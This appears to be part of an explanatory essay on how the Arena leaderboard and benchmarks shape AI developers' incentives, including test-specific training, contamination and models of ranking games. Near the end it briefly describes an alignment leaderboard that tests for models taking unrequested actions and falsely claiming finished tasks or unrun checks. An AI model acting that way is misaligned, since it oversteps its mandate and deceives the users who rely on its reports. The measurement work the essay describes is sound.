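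Competition should reduce this power. In a simple economic model, a monopoly has the most power, and two platforms with perfectly interchangeable services have none. AI leaderboards aren't interchangeable, since few have as many human votes as Arena. Several leaderboards also wouldn't help much if they all copied the same ranking, because a reader who switched would get the same advice.

In the same model, personalization increases a platform's power. Arena's router, Max, for example, picks the model for each prompt. A visitor to the leaderboard can ignore the top-ranked model, but someone using Max gets whichever model it selects unless they switch it off. This gives Arena far more control over which models answer those prompts than its leaderboard could.

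The strength of the effect also determines how much a developer can gain without improving anything. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write a participant's revenue as

Y = h(X) + βf(X) + Z,

where h(X) is the revenue an offering X would earn without the platform's help, f(X) is 1 if the platform promotes it and 0 if not, and Z is random noise. β measures the strength of performativity. If first place is worth β = $50 million to a developer, then a trick that secures first place and leaves the model's real appeal unchanged is also worth $50 million. If nobody acted on the ranking, the trick would be worthless. A leaderboard with a lot of influence therefore gives developers more reason to game it.

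An operator can also steer developers by choosing what to rank. By October 2026 Arena had added an alignment leaderboard, which checks whether models take actions nobody asked for, attribute statements to the wrong source, or claim to have finished a task when they haven't. According to IT之家, several OpenAI models were near the top of the preliminary table, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in sixth place. If developers now work harder to reduce false claims of completion, Arena will have changed the models even if their rankings stay the same.

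Researchers could measure Arena's influence on developers by tracking false claims of completion, which Arena ranks, and a similar fault that it doesn't rank, using a test that Arena doesn't run. If false claims fell from 10% of tasks to 4% over a year and the other fault fell from 10% to 7%, the leaderboard might account for 3 of the 6 percentage points by which false claims fell. That estimate would be too high if developers had planned to concentrate on false claims anyway, and Arena may have chosen to rank them because developers were already worried about them.

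### What a causal test would need

The effect of rank on users is fairly easy to measure. Arena could take models whose scores are too close to separate, show them in a random order to different visitors, and record which model each visitor chooses to chat with. This needn't mislead anyone, because the order of tied models is already arbitrary. If 10% of visitors would normally choose the model in second place, about 3,500 visitors in each group would be enough to detect a 21% relative increase, to 12.1%, with 80% probability. Arena says it has tens of millions of visitors a month.

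The effect of a published score is much harder to separate from the effect of quality. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that researchers can recover the effect of a prediction from ordinary records if they know what was predicted and the predictor was suitably randomized or gave discrete outputs. That guarantee fails if the predictor is continuous and deterministic. Arena scores are continuous, but ranks are discrete, so two models with almost the same score can have different ranks. A researcher could compare what happened to models on either side of a boundary, as in the study of ad slots. That would show the effect of being first rather than second, but not of being 50 points further ahead.

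Neither of these tests is enough to show that the ranking affects the later order. For that to happen, users have to respond to the ranking, their response has to help the developer, and that help has to lead to a better model. Nobody can test this whole process by randomizing what each visitor sees, because all developers see the same table and compete for the same customers. The link from ad positions to performative power assumes that one person's response doesn't affect another's, which is reasonable for clicks over a short period but not for competing companies.

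Luck in the votes can move a model several places, as it did with Cohere's identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, and this creates a natural experiment. Researchers could estimate how much luck affected a model's launch score by comparing that score with one from separate, later votes. They could then check whether the developers of lucky models went on to release better successors.

There have been too few models for this to work well. Raman and colleagues found 106 occasions when a developer replaced its top model. If luck at launch has a standard deviation of 5 points and successors' scores vary by 30 points for other reasons, a test with 106 cases would reliably detect an effect only when each lucky point raised the successor's score by at least about 1.6 points, which is hard to believe. Detecting a more plausible 0.1 points would require about 28,000 releases. If most of the benefit goes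 to whoever is first, the effect should be easier to see in each case, but there are even fewer cases to study.

Changes in taste are easier to test than the effects of money. Arena could show today's voters pairs of answers from 2024 battles and see whether they choose the same winners. Different choices would show that voters' taste had changed, but not whether the models caused the change. To test whether they did, researchers could randomly assign people to use either a plain or an effusive version of the same model for a few months, then ask both groups to vote on the same anonymous pairs.

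## Do rankings still track quality once developers aim at them?

Suppose model A answers 70% of a test's questions correctly, model B answers 65%, and A is the better model. If both developers train for the test and gain 10 points each, A still leads, but anyone who reads its 80% as a measure of ability will expect too much. If only B's developer trains for the test, B leads by 75 to 70 even though A is better. And if the test consists of school trivia, A can lead without either developer training for it and still be the worse choice for someone who needs contracts checked.

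A test can lose its validity because scores rise without an improvement in ability, because the order of models becomes wrong, or because the test doesn't resemble real use. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others. On Arena, the first problem is also hard to detect, because a gain that every developer shares doesn't change the scores.

### Practice without the answers

The crudest way to inflate a score is to train on the test's own questions and answers. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) study a broader practice, training on the test task, which they don't regard as misconduct. It means using knowledge of what a test asks when deciding how to train. For example, a developer who knows that a benchmark has four-option science questions can train a model on thousands of similar ones. The model isn't trained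 on the test's answers, but it learns the format and the kind of reasoning involved.

Much of this is sensible, since training on maths problems may well make a model better at maths. But it distorts comparisons with models that haven't had the same training. On MMLU, newer models seemed more accurate than older ones for the same amount of computing power. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues adjusted for this by tuning all the models on the same task data, both generations followed the same curve of accuracy against computing power. Some abilities had also seemed to emerge suddenly in large models, but after the adjustment, accuracy began to rise at much smaller sizes.

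The newer models may still have been better to use, since most people want a model that can do the task without further training. But the original scores were poor evidence that developers had found a better way to do the initial training.

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar result for reasoning tests. Fine-tuned versions of a model beat the base model by 27% on average, but the gap almost disappeared after a short round of reinforcement learning made the models familiar with the task. This training needs only the test questions, so researchers can use it on benchmarks that have no separate training data. However, models that had learned from a stronger model's answers seemed to keep some real improvement in reasoning.

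It can be hard to distinguish practice from leaked answers. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), researchers trained Olmo 3, an open model, on worked solutions to murder mysteries from a reasoning benchmark called MuSR. Training with exact copies of the mysteries raised its accuracy from 66.0% to 87.1%. Near-copies raised it to between 85.8% and 86.8%, so a filter that removed only exact copies would have prevented almost none of the gain. Accuracy on six other tests didn't fall, so a developer checking them would have seen no warning sign. Part of the gain may have been real skill. Olmo scored 4 to 5 points lower when a weaker model wrote the solutions, which suggests that the quality of the reasoning mattered too.

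### A game with ranks as prizes

Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, ask when developers have a reason to do this kind of training. In their game, each developer has a model with latent quality θ, which its rivals know but the leaderboard's operator doesn't. The developer can add an effort e, in the form of benchmark-specific training. This raises the model's score, v(θ, e), without changing its latent quality. The developer's payoff is

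U = R(rank) − c(e),

where R is the reward for the model's rank and c is the cost of the effort.

The analysis makes three assumptions about scores. With equal effort, the better model scores higher. More effort brings smaller and smaller gains, and the score eventually levels off. The extra effort a weaker model needs to match a stronger one doesn't shrink as the target score rises. The analysis also assumes that each unit of effort costs at least as much as the one before.

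Chen and colleagues prove that the models are ranked correctly in any equilibrium, meaning any state in which no developer wants to change its effort. Suppose the weaker model, B, ranked above the stronger one, A. A's developer could reach B's score for no more than B's developer would save by dropping to A's score. So if the higher place is worth the money to B's developer, it is also worth the money to A's. At least one of them would therefore want to change its effort, so this cannot be an equilibrium.

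They also prove that nobody does any benchmark-specific training at an equilibrium. The developer of the last-ranked model gets the last prize anyway, so it saves money by doing none. The next developer up can then stay ahead without any effort, and the same reasoning continues to the top of the table. (This requires that the weaker model doesn't win ties.) The arrangement lasts only if, for every rank r below the first,

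c(effort needed to overtake the model above) ≥ R(r − 1) − R(r).

If the reward for overtaking a neighbor exceeds the effort required at even one rank, no equilibrium exists. Chen and colleagues in places attribute this to flat rewards, but under their theorem flat rewards favor an equilibrium, while large jumps in reward between neighboring ranks can prevent one. They also write that current benchmarks generally have no equilibrium. That seems plausible near the top of a crowded table, where overtaking takes little effort and first place is valuable, but they don't measure what any rank is worth.

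To see why the race doesn't settle, suppose B's developer always needs 18 more units of effort than A's to reach the same score, and first place is worth 100 units. If neither makes any effort, B's developer can take first place with just over 18 units. A's developer can take it back with a tiny effort, B's developer can add a little more, and so on. Once B's developer reaches 100 units, first place is no longer worth the effort, so it gives up. A's developer then stops too, because it can win without trying, and B's developer can start again. If first place were worth only 15 units, B's developer would never have started.

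The proof that equilibria rank models correctly covers only developers who each settle on a fixed effort. If the developers in the same example instead choose at random and in secret, there is an equilibrium in which each makes no effort 18% of the time. Otherwise, A's developer picks any effort up to 82 with equal probability, and B's picks any effort from 18 to 100 in the same way. The weaker model then comes first 48% of the time, and the two developers together use up an average of 82 of the 100 units that first place is worth. So when overtaking takes little effort, the ranking can be little better than chance even if both developers act rationally.

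### The same practice for every model

An operator usually can't change the rewards, which come from customers, investors and publicity, but it can make it harder for developers to overtake each other. In tune-before-test, the operator trains every model on the same benchmark-specific data before testing it. Models gain much less from this step if they have already been trained on similar data. Developers who want to get further ahead then have to work for the small improvements that are left.

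Chen and colleagues tried this on Winogrande, a commonsense test of working out what a pronoun refers to. They trained Qwen2.5 models of several sizes, using size as a stand-in for latent quality, and fitted a curve to each model's accuracy. Without any shared training, 18 extra steps of eight examples each were enough to change the order of two models. After 500 shared steps, the 7-billion-parameter model would need 5,890 extra steps to match the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy of 91.0%. After 3,000 shared steps, changing any place in the ranking would take at least 384,668 extra steps, or about 3.1 million examples.

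The number is extrapolated from fitted curves because nobody trained a model for that long, and it depends heavily on where each curve levels off. For example, a model that would eventually reach 91.0% if its curve levelled off at 91.1% would never reach it if the curve levelled off at 90.9%. The general pattern is therefore much more believable than the exact figure.

Far less shared training might be enough. Chen and colleagues estimate that if moving up one rank were worth 1,000 training steps, about four shared steps would stop one model from overtaking another, even in the pair where this is hardest to prevent. This is a rule of thumb that leaves out a constant factor, and a real operator wouldn't know how many steps a rank is worth.

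The method also makes different benchmarks agree more. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, compared 61 models on 24 benchmarks. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of models in the same order and 0 if they agree on half of the pairs. The average tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so two benchmarks agreed, on average, on about 76% of model pairs before and 88% after. Within a single model family, agreement became nearly perfect.

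But benchmarks can agree without being right. The 24 benchmarks might agree about which models learn fastest from examples, which doesn't much help someone who will use a model as released. Zhang and colleagues recommend direct testing for judging whether a model is ready for use.

Chen and colleagues tested the game's assumptions on nine benchmarks and found that they mostly hold, with a few anomalies. On some benchmarks, such as HellaSwag, a smaller model couldn't catch up with a larger one however much it was trained, so its developer would have no reason to try. The researchers expect real competitors to be closer in ability than the models they tested. They had to assume that the different sizes of Qwen2.5 had received about the same amount of benchmark training beforehand.

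Two simplifications matter more for a leaderboard like Arena. The game assumes one true order of models, but developers have lasting strengths in different areas, so the right order depends on how much each area counts. The game also assumes exact scores, while Arena relies on noisy votes. With noise, a small improvement only makes overtaking a rival somewhat more likely, so expected reward no longer jumps suddenly. That could let the competition reach a stable point, but perhaps one where every developer does some benchmark-specific training.

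### Closed models and human votes

To use tune-before-test on closed models, an operator would need each developer, including those of the leading models, to agree to provide access to its weights or a fine-tuning service. The operator would also have to trust that every service trained models the same way, since a company could quietly optimize its own for this test.

Shared tuning is harder to apply to rankings based on human votes. Winogrande has correct answers to train on, but Arena would have to use something like its past battles. In the ArenaHard experiment, training on such data had a large effect on a small model judged by an AI. Shared tuning might cancel the advantage of a vote-winning style, much as style control tries to do with a statistical correction. But people would then be voting on models that nobody can use, while Arena wants to test the models that developers release.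 Arena could publish the results in a separate table, though tuning hundreds of models and keeping up with new ones would be expensive.

A deeper problem with the theory is that arena scores have no ceiling, because a model can always beat its rivals by a little more. On Winogrande, gains from practice have to run out because no model can score above 100%. Arena gains from making answers longer or warmer probably run out too, but a developer can look for another habit that voters like, and shared tuning on old battles wouldn't cover that new habit.

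### When larger rewards help

Developers in Chen and colleagues' game can't improve their models' latent quality, so all their effort is wasted from the public's point of view. *Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) lets contestants make two kinds of effort and reaches almost the opposite conclusion about rewards. Its examples of contests include Kaggle, a site for machine learning competitions, and the race between companies to build language models.

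Creative effort, a, goes into things like new methods, and it pays off more for contestants with greater ability, θ. Mechanistic effort, b, goes into routine work such as trying thousands of settings, and it pays off equally for everyone. AI tools with capability γ make routine work more productive. A contestant's expected performance is

μ = ν(a, θ) + ξ(b; γ).

The organizer wants creative effort but can see only the total of creative and routine effort. Qiu and colleagues call it manipulation when competition makes a contestant put in more routine effort, but no more creative effort, than it would without prizes.

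Larger prizes can reduce manipulation because routine work has diminishing returns. Suppose that after b units of routine work, one more adds 10/(1 + b) points, while a weak contestant's first unit of creative work would add 2. Routine work adds more until b reaches 4, where the two are equal. With a small prize, the contestant might stop at b = 3 and do no creative work. A larger prize might make it worth going past b = 4, where creative work is worthwhile too.

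Qiu and colleagues therefore recommend more skewed prizes, but they use "skewed" in an unusual sense. One set of prizes is more skewed than another if every gap between neighboring ranks is at least as large, so (6, 4, 3, 0) is more skewed than (6, 5, 4, 3). Replacing (6, 3, 1) with (10, 0, 0) widens the gap between first and second but removes the one between second and third, so the theorem doesn't cover that change. It therefore doesn't support giving everything to the winner. With more skewed prizes, fewer contestants rely on routine work alone, but those who still do will do at least as much of it as before.

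AI makes this remedy less reliable. If AI raises the return on routine work far enough, even the most able contestants stop making creative effort, and results no longer show who is more able. The paper's evidence comes from about 1,500 public scripts written for 28 Kaggle contests between 2010 and 2021. A language model counted the creative and routine techniques in each script. Stronger contestants used clearly more creative techniques but about the same number of routine ones. This supports the idea that the two kinds of effort behave differently, but the contestants were people working before ChatGPT, not companies training language models.

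Whether a more valuable first place leads developers to improve their models or only tune them for the test probably depends on the time available. In the last weeks before a release, a developer can't do much about its model's underlying ability, so a larger reward mostly encourages tuning. Over a year or two, it can also hire researchers and try new ideas, and the reward may pay for some of that.

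### How many tasks must a developer train on?

Many leaderboards combine several tasks into one ranking, so a developer can choose which tasks to train for. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tasks a developer would need to train a given model on to put it first. They treat each task as a voter who ranks the models, and training on a task as a bribe that moves one model to the top of that voter's list. They assume that the model gets a perfect score on every task it trains on and does no worse on the others, so real developers would usually need more tasks.

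The number of tasks a model must improve on to overtake the leader depends on how the leaderboard combines them. With an ordinary average, large gains on a few tasks can be enough. If a model averages 70% over 57 subjects and the leader averages 80%, the model needs more than 570 additional percentage points in total to pass it. Raising ten subjects from 40% to 100% would add 600.

Mean win rate limits the value of such gains. It averages the share of rivals a model beats on each task, so a perfect score counts for no more than a narrow first place. If a model beats half of its rivals on every task and the leader beats 90% of them, training on one task raises the model's share on that task by at most 50 percentage points, so it would have to train on about 80% of the tasks to catch up.

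Gordienko and colleagues used results for 22 models on MMLU and 4,507 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. The table shows how many tasks the median model would need.

| How the leaderboard combines tasks | MMLU, 57 subjects | BIG-Bench Hard, 24 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Majority of tasks in each pairing of models | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
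| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

A model already near the top needs far fewer subjects. With at most five MMLU subjects, three of the 22 models (14%) could reach first place when ranked by the average, and one (5%) could when ranked by mean win rate.

Gordienko and colleagues also prove that finding the cheapest set of tasks under mean win rate is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This difficulty offers little protection in practice, because standard optimization software found exact answers for both benchmarks.

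Arena's Bradley–Terry scores also depend on which answer wins, not on how much better it was, which should make it hard to top the overall table by excelling at only a few kinds of request. But rankings based on wins can change when other models enter or leave. Partly for this reason, a 2025 leaderboard from HELM, a benchmark suite from Stanford, used average scores instead of mean win rate. Counting wins also doesn't protect against a change that helps on every kind of request. A friendlier tone, for example, could win votes on code, letters and medical questions without the developer training separately for any of them.

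### Keeping the tasks secret

Another defense is to hide what the test will contain. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues study an operator that wants models to do well on every task that matters to society but knows only some of those tasks. If the operator publishes a fixed list, developers have no incentive to work on anything else. If it picks one task at random from a private list, a developer has to prepare for anything that might be on it. This can include useful tasks the operator has never thought of, as long as the developer thinks the operator might have.

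The benefit depends on what developers expect. Truong and colleagues prove that society's loss, compared with the best possible model, is at most

4B × TV(μ, π).

μ gives each task's importance to society, and π gives the developer's estimate of how likely each task is to come up. TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. B is the most that the choice of model could change the score on any task. So a developer that correctly guesses what matters, and assumes the operator knows it too, will build the best model for society.

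A score from one task is very noisy, but using more tasks reveals more about the private list. With k tasks per round and N tasks in total, the limit on the loss after t rounds becomes

4B × kt / (kt + N),

assuming the developer starts out with well-founded beliefs. With 400 tasks and four per round, the limit is 0.36B after ten rounds. After 34 rounds it exceeds B, and since the loss can't be larger than B anyway, the guarantee is then worthless. With 32 tasks per round, this happens in the fifth round.

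Secrecy therefore only gives the operator time to fix the list. In the paper, the operator finds tasks that the test neglects, for example from users' complaints, and shifts some of the weight toward them each round. Once the mix of tasks matches what matters, developers can know the mix without doing harm. Truong and colleagues simulated this with 400 tasks based on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The tasks covered eight skills, of which the operator at first knew only four. Without corrections, the loss kept growing. When the operator shifted 10% or 20% of the weight per round, the loss peaked and then fell. The worst results came from revealing many tasks and rarely updating them, which is how many public benchmarks work.

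When tasks are secret, outsiders can't check whether the questions are fair or the answers correct. The operator must also keep the tasks secret from developers who may be its customers.

Arena already has something like a random draw because its users bring new requests every day, which makes answers hard to memorize. But the large developers have seen so many of the prompts that they must know the usual mix quite well, so it is largely no longer secret from them. It matters more whether the requests resemble other people's work. Arena doesn't choose the requests, and Truong and colleagues point out that biases in who uses the site can affect its results.

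### Agreement with other measures

If arena scores reflect latent quality, they should agree with other good measures of it. *DualEval* found that its rankings of 18 models agreed only moderately with standard benchmarks. This evidence is indirect, because the rankings used scores from Arena's reward model rather than votes.

Developers aiming at Arena don't explain all of the disagreement. The standard benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues studied used no human votes, yet before shared tuning they put about a quarter of model pairs in different orders. Benchmarks can also share a bias. If developers train for both Arena and a popular maths test, high scores on the two will agree even if neither is a good measure of how well the model handles unfamiliar work.

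Arena scores could also correlate strongly with quality across all models and still be a poor guide to which of the top ten is best. If latent quality has a standard deviation of 100 points across all models, and each score also includes an Arena-specific part with a standard deviation of 30 points, the correlation between score and quality is 0.96. The higher-scoring of two random models is then the better one 91% of the time. But if quality among the leading models has a standard deviation of only 15 points, the correlation among them drops to 0.45, and the higher-scoring model is the better one only 65% of the time.

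One overall ranking also hides differences between uses. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) compared separate rankings for combinations of language and task with rankings from random subsets of the data. In the separate rankings, many more pairs of models had a predicted win rate close to 0% or 100%. Two models that look almost equal overall can therefore be far apart for someone who writes fiction in Portuguese. This mismatch between the overall ranking and particular uses can arise without any gaming, and an operator can reduce it by publishing more specific rankings.

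Arena's alignment leaderboard tests for faults that voters may not notice, such as a well-written report describing checks the model never ran. These faults matter most when a model works as an agent, carrying out a series of steps on its own, because the user may see only the final result.

These tests broaden Arena's evaluations but don't fix the overall chat score, which still depends on votes. They could show how much voters miss. If models with high arena scores made false claims as often as models far below them, anyone who delegates work to an agent would have good reason to look at the alignment table first.

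Developers can also target the alignment leaderboard. A developer could train a model to be careful about the faults that Arena tests, in the kinds of tasks Arena uses, and leave similar faults elsewhere. Truong and colleagues' analysis suggests that Arena could discourage this by keeping some tests private and regularly adding faults that users report from their own work.
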